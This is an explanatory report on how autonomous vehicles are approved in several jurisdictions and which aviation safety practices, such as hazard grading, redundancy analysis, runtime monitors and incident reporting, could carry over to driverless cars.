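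An operator can avoid the problem by taking its cars off the road before conditions get bad. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause was easy to justify because city officials were already asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. But pausing service works only for hazards that someone can forecast. The power cut came without warning, and although Waymo knew on 18 November that a storm was coming, it evidently did not know which streets would flood.

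In California, driverless cars may not enter an area closed for a public safety incident, and any already inside must leave, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car that stops when its software cannot interpret a situation cannot leave until the software works out a route or a person helps, and remote staff are likely to have the longest queue during a large emergency.

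## How are autonomous vehicles approved today?

Countries differ on who must be convinced that an automated car is safe, and whether this happens before or after the car reaches the road. In the United States, Waymo needed state permits to run driverless cars in California, but no federal agency had to approve its driving beforehand. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

| Place | Who must be convinced | When | Main test |
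|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nobody beforehand; NHTSA can act later | After deployment | Equipment standards; no defect that poses an unreasonable risk |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Before testing and before commercial use | No "unreasonable risk" |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Before sale | No unreasonable risk, shown partly through set traffic scenarios |
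| Great Britain | The government | Before use without a driver in control | As safe as a "careful and competent" human driver |
| China | National ministries and city governments | Before a pilot or a local service | Conditions set for each pilot or city |

### What an American carmaker certifies

In the United States, NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to. Under aviation's type certification, the regulator must be satisfied that a design meets the standards before approving it.

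The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. They limit a car's stopping distance but do not test whether software can drive through a city. A company can therefore add a driverless system to an ordinary car, keep the steering wheel and pedals, and put it into service without any federal examination of how it drives.

NHTSA relies on monitoring vehicles once they are on the road. It requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reports involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

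One argument for this approach is that no affordable test could have shown beforehand that fatal crashes would be rare enough. Companies also change their software often, so an approval could soon be out of date. The main objection is that somebody has to encounter a fault before the regulator learns of it. Crash reports also miss some warning signs, such as a car driving into a closed lane without hitting anything.

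NHTSA wants to add a test of how automated vehicles drive. On 10 March 2026, it began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the effort as a response to mishaps on the road. By law, such a standard must be practicable and use objective terms. That is easy for brakes, since any laboratory can measure a stopping distance. A test for roadworks, however, would have to specify the cones, signs and lighting, and developers could then train their systems on those layouts. A learned system may also behave differently each time it meets the same scenario, as Liu and colleagues point out. A single pass therefore proves little, and the standard might have to set an acceptable failure rate over many runs.

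### The car without a brake pedal

A manufacturer needs federal permission before it can sell a vehicle that lacks required equipment, such as Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox at first certified its vehicles itself, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. The agency ended the investigation in 2025 by granting an exemption, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all federal standards, according to Just Auto.

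Unlike that exemption, NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* allows a commercial service. It excuses Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes. NHTSA accepted that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026) and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The exemption also lets NHTSA set the fleet's operating terms and relax them as the technology matures. NHTSA lacks this control over Waymo's current fleet, which needed no exemption.

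Tesla took a different route with its Cybercab, which also has no pedals or steering wheel. It certified that the car met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers about 1,000 vehicles and examines how much Tesla's certification relied on its judgment that certain standards did not apply.

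One of the federal safety standards requires a foot control for the brakes. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Tesla's public reply was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA can read the answers, but outsiders cannot judge Tesla's reasoning.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing the brake rule so that vehicles designed never to have a human driver would no longer need a hand or foot brake control, though they would still have to meet the same stopping distances (*Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once this and similar updates are complete. Vehicles like Zoox's would then lose the one federal review they now receive before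 deployment. If the driving-performance standard arrives later, there will be a period with neither the review nor the standard.

### California's permits

California examines the driving system as well as the vehicle. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, the California DMV requires a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Cars and other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase, and heavy vehicles must cover 500,000.

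The mileage requirement can mainly detect very bad systems. At Waymo's benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.19 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. A car with ten times that rate would still have about a 15% chance of completing the distance without an injury crash.

The safety case is potentially a much better safeguard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, says that California's version must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. NHTSA had for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approved nor commented on.

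The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it finds that the company has tested enough to show no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, death or injury. The rules do not define that phrase, so the decision depends heavily on the officials and experts who read the case. A company must apply for a modified permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and to the days on which it operates.

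Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can revoke a permit over an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used in its freeway order against Waymo. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Congress could override much of this. In February 2026, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set national safety standards and preempt state laws on automated vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). Versions from 2017 and 2021 never became law (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In May, another House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that would create the first federal framework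 for autonomous commercial vehicles, such as lorries (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Approval before sale in Europe

European manufacturers need type approval before they can sell a car. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), set the first international approval rules for a system that takes over the driving. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h.

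Regulation 157 shows what an objective driving requirement can look like. Suppose another vehicle cuts in ahead, travelling more slowly. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the current speed difference *v* in metres per second, is more than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds gives the system time to react. If the speed difference is 10 metres per second, the result is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other driver's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An engineer can stage this on a track and measure whether a vehicle passes. But the formula covers only one manoeuvre, on roads without pedestrians or junctions.

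Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, an organised way to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also show how the car handles relevant traffic scenarios, prove that its simulations are credible and report on the car's performance after sale (European Commission). A national authority checks all this before approval, usually with help from a testing organisation called a technical service. National governments can still decide where driverless services may run.

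The regulation lets the manufacturer set its own acceptance criteria, the thresholds it must meet to call the remaining risk acceptable. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American death rate in 2013. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

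For now, the EU also limits the number of cars. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the exemptions available to driverless vehicles since 2022 apply only if no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type are registered each year. At ten hours a day each, 1,500 cars would take about five and a half years to drive those 30 million hours. The European Commission had aimed to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. It began lifting the limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

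### The UN's two new regulations

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-rules forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, including those in cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, monitor them in service and record safety data. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case.

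The two sets have different legal effects. The first is a global technical regulation, which takes effect in a country only through that country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The United States' vote for it commits NHTSA to consider it but does not replace self-certification.

The second, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries in a formal treaty notice on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth object. UN News had expected the new framework to take effect sooner, within about a month.

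The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle that runs with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator. Giving the authorities false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime.

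The phrase "careful and competent" comes from British traffic law. Courts use it to judge something a driver has already done, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist, but the government has to apply it in advance to every trip a self-driving system might make. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

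China divides the decision between national ministries and cities. Under a pilot programme that began in November 2023, a carmaker and a vehicle operator apply together, and the ministries assess the vehicle before allowing it on selected roads. The ministries approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Robotaxi companies get their permits mainly from city governments, and Beijing and Shenzhen have their own regulations for automated vehicles. A robotaxi company therefore has to satisfy each new city, much as Waymo must deal with each American state.

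### What the technical standards cover

Laws that require "no unreasonable risk" leave engineers to work out how to show that a car meets the requirement. Four documents address different parts of this problem. For example, a car on a snowy road might fail to find the edge of its lane for several reasons. If the heater that keeps its camera clear has broken, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If the camera works but no lane line is visible, it falls under ISO 21448. If the network learned from too few snowy images, it falls under ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 covers the overall argument that the car is safe despite all three problems.

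**ISO 26262** covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily someone could control the outcome. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driver may be able to steer through a brief loss of power assistance, which lowers the rating, but an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to do this.

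At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take almost seven years to drive that long. The target applies to worn-out or broken hardware. ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software mistakes, and a neural network can misread a clear image without any hardware failing.

**ISO 21448** covers hazards that occur when the car's design or sensors are not good enough for the situation, even though nothing is broken. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

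| Area | Example on a snowy road | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known and safe | A light dusting of snow; tests show that the car still finds the lane line | Confirm this again after each change |
| 2. Known and unsafe | Deep snow hides every line, and the car straddles two streams of traffic | Improve the system or exclude deep snow from its ODD |
| 3. Unknown and unsafe | Meltwater has frozen in the groove of an old line and shines like fresh paint | Search for such cases in road tests, simulation and accident data |
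| 4. Unknown and safe | Road salt has turned the snow grey; nobody has tested this, but the car would cope | Test it when it comes to light |

Suppose a test car follows the frozen groove. Engineers now know about the scenario, so it moves from area 3 to area 2. They might retrain the lane detector and make the car compare the lanes it detects with its map. If tests then show that the car stays in the correct lane, the scenario moves to area 1.

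The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough to accept. Engineers can list what is in area 2 but can only estimate the size of area 3. A falling rate of surprises per thousand miles is encouraging, but thousands of rare hazards may remain.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, extends the first two standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements for a model, the choice and quality of training data, testing, and checks after the car enters service. It is close to aviation's learning assurance but does not have the same legal force as an aviation regulator's rules.

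UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product, including maintenance, people's interactions with the vehicle and lessons from incidents. It lists many topics that the case must address, so that developers are less likely to overlook one. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a driving test.

Liu and colleagues consider all four standards inadequate for Level 4 and 5 vehicles. They argue that the standards focus on the vehicle and its malfunctions instead of its behaviour in traffic, and that they test predetermined scenarios when learned systems need a statistical assessment. The criticism fits ISO 26262 better than UL 4600, which calls for the developer to argue that the vehicle behaves safely. But a developer can meet UL 4600 without an outsider watching the car drive. Liu and colleagues propose independent driving tests like those they ran on Autoware, so they have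 a stake in that approach.

### From claim to evidence

Waymo published an outline of its safety case in 2023. Its main claim is that its driverless service shows an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how ISO 26262 defines safety. Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the system's architecture, those that come from its driving behaviour, and those that arise while the service is running. It sets acceptance criteria for areas such as collision avoidance, predicted crash risk, obeying traffic laws and cybersecurity, and reviews the evidence before releasing new software.

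A small part of such a case might concern closed freeway lanes. This simplified version is invented, but it follows the usual steps.

1. **Claim:** this version of the software does not create an unreasonable risk by entering closed lanes.
2. **Argument:** the car recognises cones and signs, its planner treats a closed lane as off limits unless an official directs it there, and staff keep cars away from planned roadworks.
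3. **Evidence:** the software stays out of the closed lane in 2,000 simulated closures and 200 track tests, and records show that staff added planned roadworks to the map before cars arrived.

Each step in the argument can be wrong. The simulated closures might all come from roads with neat rows of cones. The planner might avoid closed lanes in every test but enter one when a lorry merges beside it. The records might cover planned works and leave out emergency repairs. "Unreasonable" also needs a threshold, since 2,000 simulations without an error would still be consistent with one error in 700 closures. Somebody has to decide whether that rate is good enough for a fleet that may pass hundreds of closures a week. When a car on the road does enter a closed lane, the company should find out which step failed.

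A complete safety case also has to cover harm that does not involve a crash. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) lists hard braking, moving doors, electric shock, medical emergencies and assaults on board among the hazards for automated vehicles. A low collision rate would not show that a passenger could get help during a heart attack.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Critics object that a company can choose the threshold, collect the evidence and then decide that it has passed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised this objection when the EU regulation was in draft and wanted authorities to set acceptable safety levels, because a manufacturer that sets its own acceptance criteria also decides how safe its vehicles have to be. The final regulation kept the manufacturer's role, although the JRC, the Commission's research service, has issued guidance on safety targets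 and acceptance criteria.

A company often has some choice of assessor too. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but the assessor can work for the company being assessed if it protects the assessor's independence. In Europe, a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, and pays the technical service that runs the tests. Much of the evidence stays confidential, so outside researchers cannot easily tell whether an assessor was too lenient.

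Companies reply that they know their systems and operating conditions best. A limit that suits a 15 mph shuttle would make little sense for a lorry on a motorway, and a fixed set of tests would encourage developers to train their systems to pass those tests. Companies also face lawsuits, recalls and the loss of permits if they set their safety standards too low. In California, officials can reject a company's safety case if it is weak, which addresses part of the criticism.

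The reply is more convincing about methods than about thresholds. The FAA lets an aircraft manufacturer propose its own way of showing compliance, but the FAA sets the limit for catastrophic failures. Similarly, for automated valet parking in the EU, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. That requirement is realistic at 30 km/h in a car park but would be much harder to impose on a city street, where another driver can make a collision unavoidable.

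## Which aerospace practices carry over to driving, and which do not?

Calls to hold driverless cars to aviation's standards often start from aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When that limit is compared with the death rate on American roads, driving looks hundreds of times more dangerous than regulators allow flying to be, mostly because the two figures cover different ranges of failures.

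### Comparing the targets

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles for 2023 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. The 2025 rate is almost the same as the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year.

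At an average speed of 30 mph, the 2023 road death rate equals about 3.8 deaths per 10 million vehicle hours, and the 2025 rate about 3.3. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition, and an aircraft may have a hundred such conditions.

| What the figure counts | Per billion hours |
|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft (limit) | 1 |
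| All catastrophic failures of aircraft systems (British target, 1960s) | 100 |
| Severe aircraft accidents from every cause (British estimate, 1960s) | 1,000 |
| Deaths on US roads from every cause (2025) | 330 |

People usually compare the first row with the last, which differ by a factor of 330. The second row is a better match for the last, and they differ by a factor of only 3.3.

The road figure counts deaths, while the aviation figures count accidents, and one airliner accident can kill everyone aboard. If every accident allowed by the second row killed 150 people, there would be 15,000 deaths per billion aircraft hours, far more than on the roads. Real airliners do much better. The road figure also covers every cause, including drunk drivers and speeding motorcyclists, whereas the second row covers only failures of aircraft systems, not pilot error.

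In a driverless car, the second difference largely disappears because the equipment does the driving. A badly judged left turn, which would be human error in an ordinary car, is a system failure in a robotaxi.

Suppose a developer applies the British regulator's method to such a car and assumes that the car could kill somebody in a hundred ways. Just matching the human death rate would require each to happen no more than 3.3 times in a billion hours. Being ten times safer than human drivers would lower the limit to 0.33, which is stricter than the limit for an airliner.

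The acceptable failure rate also depends on the size of the fleet. The FAA describes an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, might meet that description with a rate of one failure in a billion hours, since it would drive only about 15 million hours a year. Americans, however, drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, or 111 billion hours at 30 mph. If every vehicle had the same failure condition, and it occurred once in a billion hours, it would occur about 110 times a year, so a national fleet would need a much lower rate.

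### Grading a car that has to detect pedestrians

Aviation engineers grade a function by what happens when it fails. The table applies the FAA's classes to pedestrian detection in a driverless car. These classifications are illustrative, since no regulator has made them.

| Failure | Likely effect | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects that a camera has failed and stops in a quiet street | Delay | Minor | D |
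| The car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there | Possible injuries | Major | C |
| The car fails to detect one pedestrian | One death | Hazardous | B |
| The car fails to detect a group on a crossing | Several deaths | Catastrophic | A |

The third row follows from the FAA's definition of a catastrophic failure condition, which requires at least two deaths. A failure that would kill a single pedestrian therefore falls in the next class down. The FAA wrote these classes mainly with people aboard the aircraft in mind, although it tells manufacturers to consider others, such as ground crew, where relevant.

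In aviation, a function's worst possible outcome sets its assurance level. A car that can miss one pedestrian can also miss several, so pedestrian detection would be Level A, or Level B on the most lenient reading. The draft machine learning standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers functions only up to Level C, so under aviation's current approach, a learned pedestrian detector working alone could not be approved for a driverless car.

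The developer could not avoid this by arguing that most streets are empty most of the time, because the safety calculation for a city car would have to assume a pedestrian is present, just as the one for autoland normally has to assume fog. Adding a supervising driver might lower the grade, because the driver could brake. Boeing relied on the crew in a similar way when it classed unintended MCAS movement as "Major".

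### A car can stop

The main reply is that a car, unlike an aircraft, can stop when something fails. A car braking hard on dry asphalt stops from 30 mph in about two seconds and from 65 mph in just over four. An airliner that loses its flight controls over an ocean may be hours from a runway. A car's backup system therefore has to work for only a few seconds and can be much simpler than the system it replaces.

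This argument is strong when the car detects that something has failed. If a camera goes dark, the car can slow down using its other sensors, and aviation's method would therefore assign the failure a lower class.

The argument is much weaker when the car's software makes an error it doesn't detect. A detector that misses a pedestrian does not report a fault, so nothing triggers a stop. The Tesla in the Mountain View crash sped up towards the barrier because its software had found what looked like a clear lane. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example in a live freeway lane in fog.

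### Looking for hazards, and checking someone else's work

Bloomfield and Rushby break aircraft safety engineering into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. A car developer can do all five because they don't depend on how the software is built. The sixth and seventh steps are to specify how the system works and to verify it, and machine learning makes both difficult. The eighth is the overall safety case.

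The practices that carry over most easily come early in the process. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the causes of modern aircraft accidents to the same early stages, so these practices are valuable even if the later steps remain unsolved. A hazard assessment that treated "flooded road" and "flooded fast road" as separate cases might have exposed the problem that led to Waymo's flood recall.

Car engineers already grade hazards under ISO 26262, but a car faces a longer list of hazards than an aircraft does. An aircraft encounters terrain, weather, birds and other aircraft, nearly all of which engineers have studied for decades. A city car also encounters unusual situations, such as a backwards-facing pickup on a tow truck, and a hazard assessment is unlikely to include every such case.

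Independent review should carry over to driving with little change, because no technical obstacle prevents it. For learned software, reviewers could test on recorded scenes that the developers never see. Developers who test against the same scenes for years gradually adjust their models to suit them, and unseen scenes would show how much of the improvement was real. However, the reviewers need to be independent of the company whose product they review. Many of the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees.

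Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who led the early drafting of UL 4600, has long argued that driverless-car companies should follow their own industry's safety standards and accept independent checks. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot who has advised NHTSA, argues that automation replaces drivers' errors with coding errors. Aviation's reviews exist to catch coding errors. Neither argument requires car companies to adopt DO-178C in full.

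### Two channels that miss the same pedestrian

The ban on single points of failure transfers well to steering, brakes and electrical power. A driverless car can have two brake circuits and two power supplies, and engineers can check that one burst pipe or blown fuse does not disable both. The rule is much harder to apply to perception.

Suppose a car has two perception channels, and each misses one hazard in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard once in

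10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, such as low sun or an object that neither model met in training. The joint rate is then about

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000

which is 500 times worse. The independent misses still happen, but they are too rare to affect the total.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
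|---|---|
| None | 1 hazard in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1% | 1 in about 1 million |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 50,000 |

A third channel would not help if the same causes made it fail too. Ariane 5's backup unit was no use because it ran the same software as the active one.

Showing that the channels share few misses takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.01% of misses have a common cause, engineers would need to examine about 30,000 misses by one channel and find that the other channel caught the hazard every time. If the first channel misses one hazard in 10,000, the car would have to encounter about 300 million hazards to produce that many misses.

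Aircraft engineers search for such shared causes in what the FAA calls common mode analysis. For two neural networks, the search would have to include the training images, the people who labelled them and the rules those people followed.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, accept that several networks working together often perform better than one, but argue that this does not provide assurance because there is no reason to suppose that the networks fail independently. They think different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail independently. For example, LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness that impairs a camera need not affect it, though heavy snow can degrade both.

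Independent sensors can also lose their advantage in the software that combines them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and LiDAR hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Jha and colleagues use the crash investigators' timeline to show how this happened. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and a car braking hard on dry asphalt can stop from 45 mph in about three seconds. But the car first classified her as a vehicle, and LiDAR then produced changing labels, including "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, and it never determined that she was crossing the car's path.

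### A simple monitor for a complex driver

Aviation engineers also use *runtime assurance* when they cannot fully trust a component. A simpler, verified monitor checks a complex function and switches to a safe fallback if the function is about to do something dangerous. The best-known version is the Simplex design, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a runtime assurance architecture.

For example, a drone with a learned controller might have to stay inside a fixed area. It flies at 20 metres per second, and a simple backup autopilot can always turn it round within 60 metres. A monitor reads the drone's position from satellite navigation and gives control to the backup when the boundary is 80 metres ahead, which leaves a margin of one second. The learned controller can fly the drone in any way inside the area, and engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch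 between them.

This arrangement could allow ML to be used in functions where it otherwise could not be. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe a typical allocation in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, in which the monitor meets Level A and the complex function meets only Level C. They consider a single ML channel without such protection unlikely to be acceptable where safety requirements are moderate or high. They also point out that a monitor that only disconnects the complex function protects against wrong outputs but not against losing the function, so the aircraft must be able to manage without it.

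Cars seem well suited to runtime assurance, since braking can serve as the backup. But the backup must be safe when the monitor uses it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the states where the backup is known to work the "high assurance region". Its design lets the complex controller leave that region if it first shows that doing so is safe. A more capable backup takes more work to develop but leaves less for the complex controller to prove while running. If a car's only backup is an emergency stop, a live freeway lane or a railway crossing lies outside the region, and the car would have to show that it could get across before entering.

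A larger problem for a car's monitor is that safety depends on where people are and where they are about to go, and no single instrument measures that. The drone's monitor needs only a position. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear reactor, which a protection system can keep safe by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling the core in detail.

A simple monitor could brake a car travelling at 30 mph whenever LiDAR detected anything within 17 metres in its path. The car needs about 13 metres to brake on dry asphalt and travels another four during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Engineers could verify this rule completely, but the car would also brake for steam, a plastic bag or falling snow. If the monitor made ten checks a second and one in 100,000 was a false alarm, the car would brake hard for no reason about once every three hours. At 65 mph, the monitor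 would have to cover about 70 metres. More things could trigger false alarms over that distance, and sudden braking is more dangerous at that speed.

Jha and colleagues explain why a better monitor brings back the problem of assuring ML. The monitor needs information about the car's surroundings in roughly as much detail as the main system does. If conventional software could provide this, the main system could use that software too, and if the monitor needs ML, that ML also has to be assured. A second learned system would also probably get less development and testing than the main one, which makes it a poor check on the main system.

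A crude monitor can also make the car less safe. If the main system moves over to give a cyclist more room, a simple lane-keeping monitor could steer the car back towards the cyclist.

Despite these difficulties, Jha and colleagues support independent monitors on the road for two limited jobs: checking that the car is within its operational design domain, and last-second protection such as automatic emergency braking. They also think conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, provided the car has an accurate model of its surroundings. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed formal rules for this kind of check.

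The paper's own proposal is to concentrate on keeping the car's model of its surroundings accurate. The car uses this model to predict what each sensor should detect next, then compares the prediction with what arrives. If a lane line fades, the software can predict where to look for it and continue the line from earlier images. A large mismatch means that a sensor or its software is wrong, or that the world has changed, perhaps because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The software then has to decide which, and this is hard in roadworks, where the cones mark a different path from the old lines. The paper is purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study, so it does not establish how often such a system would decide correctly.

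### Changing the software

The FAA requires more of manufacturers for larger changes to a certified aircraft. For a small change, the manufacturer may only have to state that the existing safety assessment still applies, while for a large one it may have to agree with the FAA on a new way of showing compliance.

Manufacturers can limit how much they recheck after a change because conventional software is traceable. If an engineer changes the code for a fuel gauge, the records show which requirements and tests are affected. Retraining a neural network, however, can change every weight in it. If a developer retrains a detector to recognise more kinds of traffic cone, nobody can show from the design that it still detects pedestrians as well as before.

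For a learned driving system, change control mostly means running all the tests again. This is practical for simulations and track tests, which might take days or weeks, but not for road evidence, because Waymo would need about a year and a half to drive 275 million miles with one version. One part of aviation's approach transfers easily, because a car company can freeze its model between releases, as the draft aviation standard requires for models in service.

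The two industries have made opposite mistakes about how quickly to release software updates. The FAA and other regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months while Boeing revised its software and they examined the changes. Waymo's June 2026 roadworks update reached its cars within two weeks, but some still entered closed lanes. A slower review might have found the weakness, but it would also have delayed any improvements the update did make.

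Operators can reduce this conflict by right away restricting where their cars drive, with little review, and changing the driving model only after full testing. Suppose a fault injures one person a month, and a proper review of the fix takes six months. Six people would be injured during the review if the cars kept driving as before, but possibly none if the operator immediately kept them off the roads where the fault matters. Waymo restricted its cars after the flood incident, and the grounding of the MAX worked on the same principle.

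### Investigating crashes and sharing near misses

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only a small selection of road crashes. It could not investigate them all, because about 100 people die on American roads each day. Serious crashes involving driverless cars are still rare enough that investigators could examine each one in depth. Waymo's published results imply three such crashes in 271 million miles.

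Investigators would learn things that crash statistics leave out. A database would record the Mountain View crash as a car hitting a barrier and omit the faded line and unrepaired crash cushion that the NTSB found. Investigators would need access to the company's sensor recordings and software, and people who could interpret them, but there are few enough cases to make this affordable.

Aviation also collects reports of mistakes and near misses, which pilots, controllers and mechanics can submit in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NHTSA's reporting rule for driverless cars covers crashes but not near misses.

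Companies could share descriptions of hazards even though their software differs. Any driverless car might meet a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, and a competitor could recreate that scene in simulation the next day. In the earlier example with 20,000 rare hazards, one fleet would find about 270 of them in 271 million miles. Five fleets that each drove that distance and shared everything would find about 1,300. Sharing would cost very little, but more than 93% of the rare hazards would still be unknown.

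The main obstacle to carrying over aviation's incident reporting to driverless cars is confidentiality. NASA can keep a pilot who reports a mistake anonymous by removing the name, because the pilot is one of many thousands. There are so few driverless-car companies that anyone who read about a robotaxi in Phoenix would probably guess whose it was. The reporting company could then face a recall or a lawsuit. Regulators would have to offer some legal protection for such reports without letting companies use them to hide dangerous faults.

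### The case against copying aviation

Roads are much less orderly than airspace. Controllers keep airliners apart, pilots follow agreed procedures, and most aircraft broadcast their positions, but none of this applies to pedestrians. Garmin's Autoland can rely on a runway database and a clear runway, while a car has to find its way around obstacles such as double-parked vans.

Aviation also relies on trained people to take over from automation, as Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA. They studied flights in which automation changed or reduced the role of one of the two pilots, and concluded that even this would require new methods of assurance. A robotaxi has no driver, so a developer who copied airliner practice would still lack a proven method for the hardest part, which is assuring safety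 without a human to take over.

Aviation's rules partly address the problem of disorder, because the FAA does not require a probability in every case. It exempts certain single failures in wheel brakes from the usual analysis, partly because circumstances vary too much for anyone to determine how often such a failure would happen or what it would do. Another rule instead ensures that the failure cannot more than double the braking distance. For some evacuation equipment, where the possible scenarios are also too varied for the usual analysis, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests.

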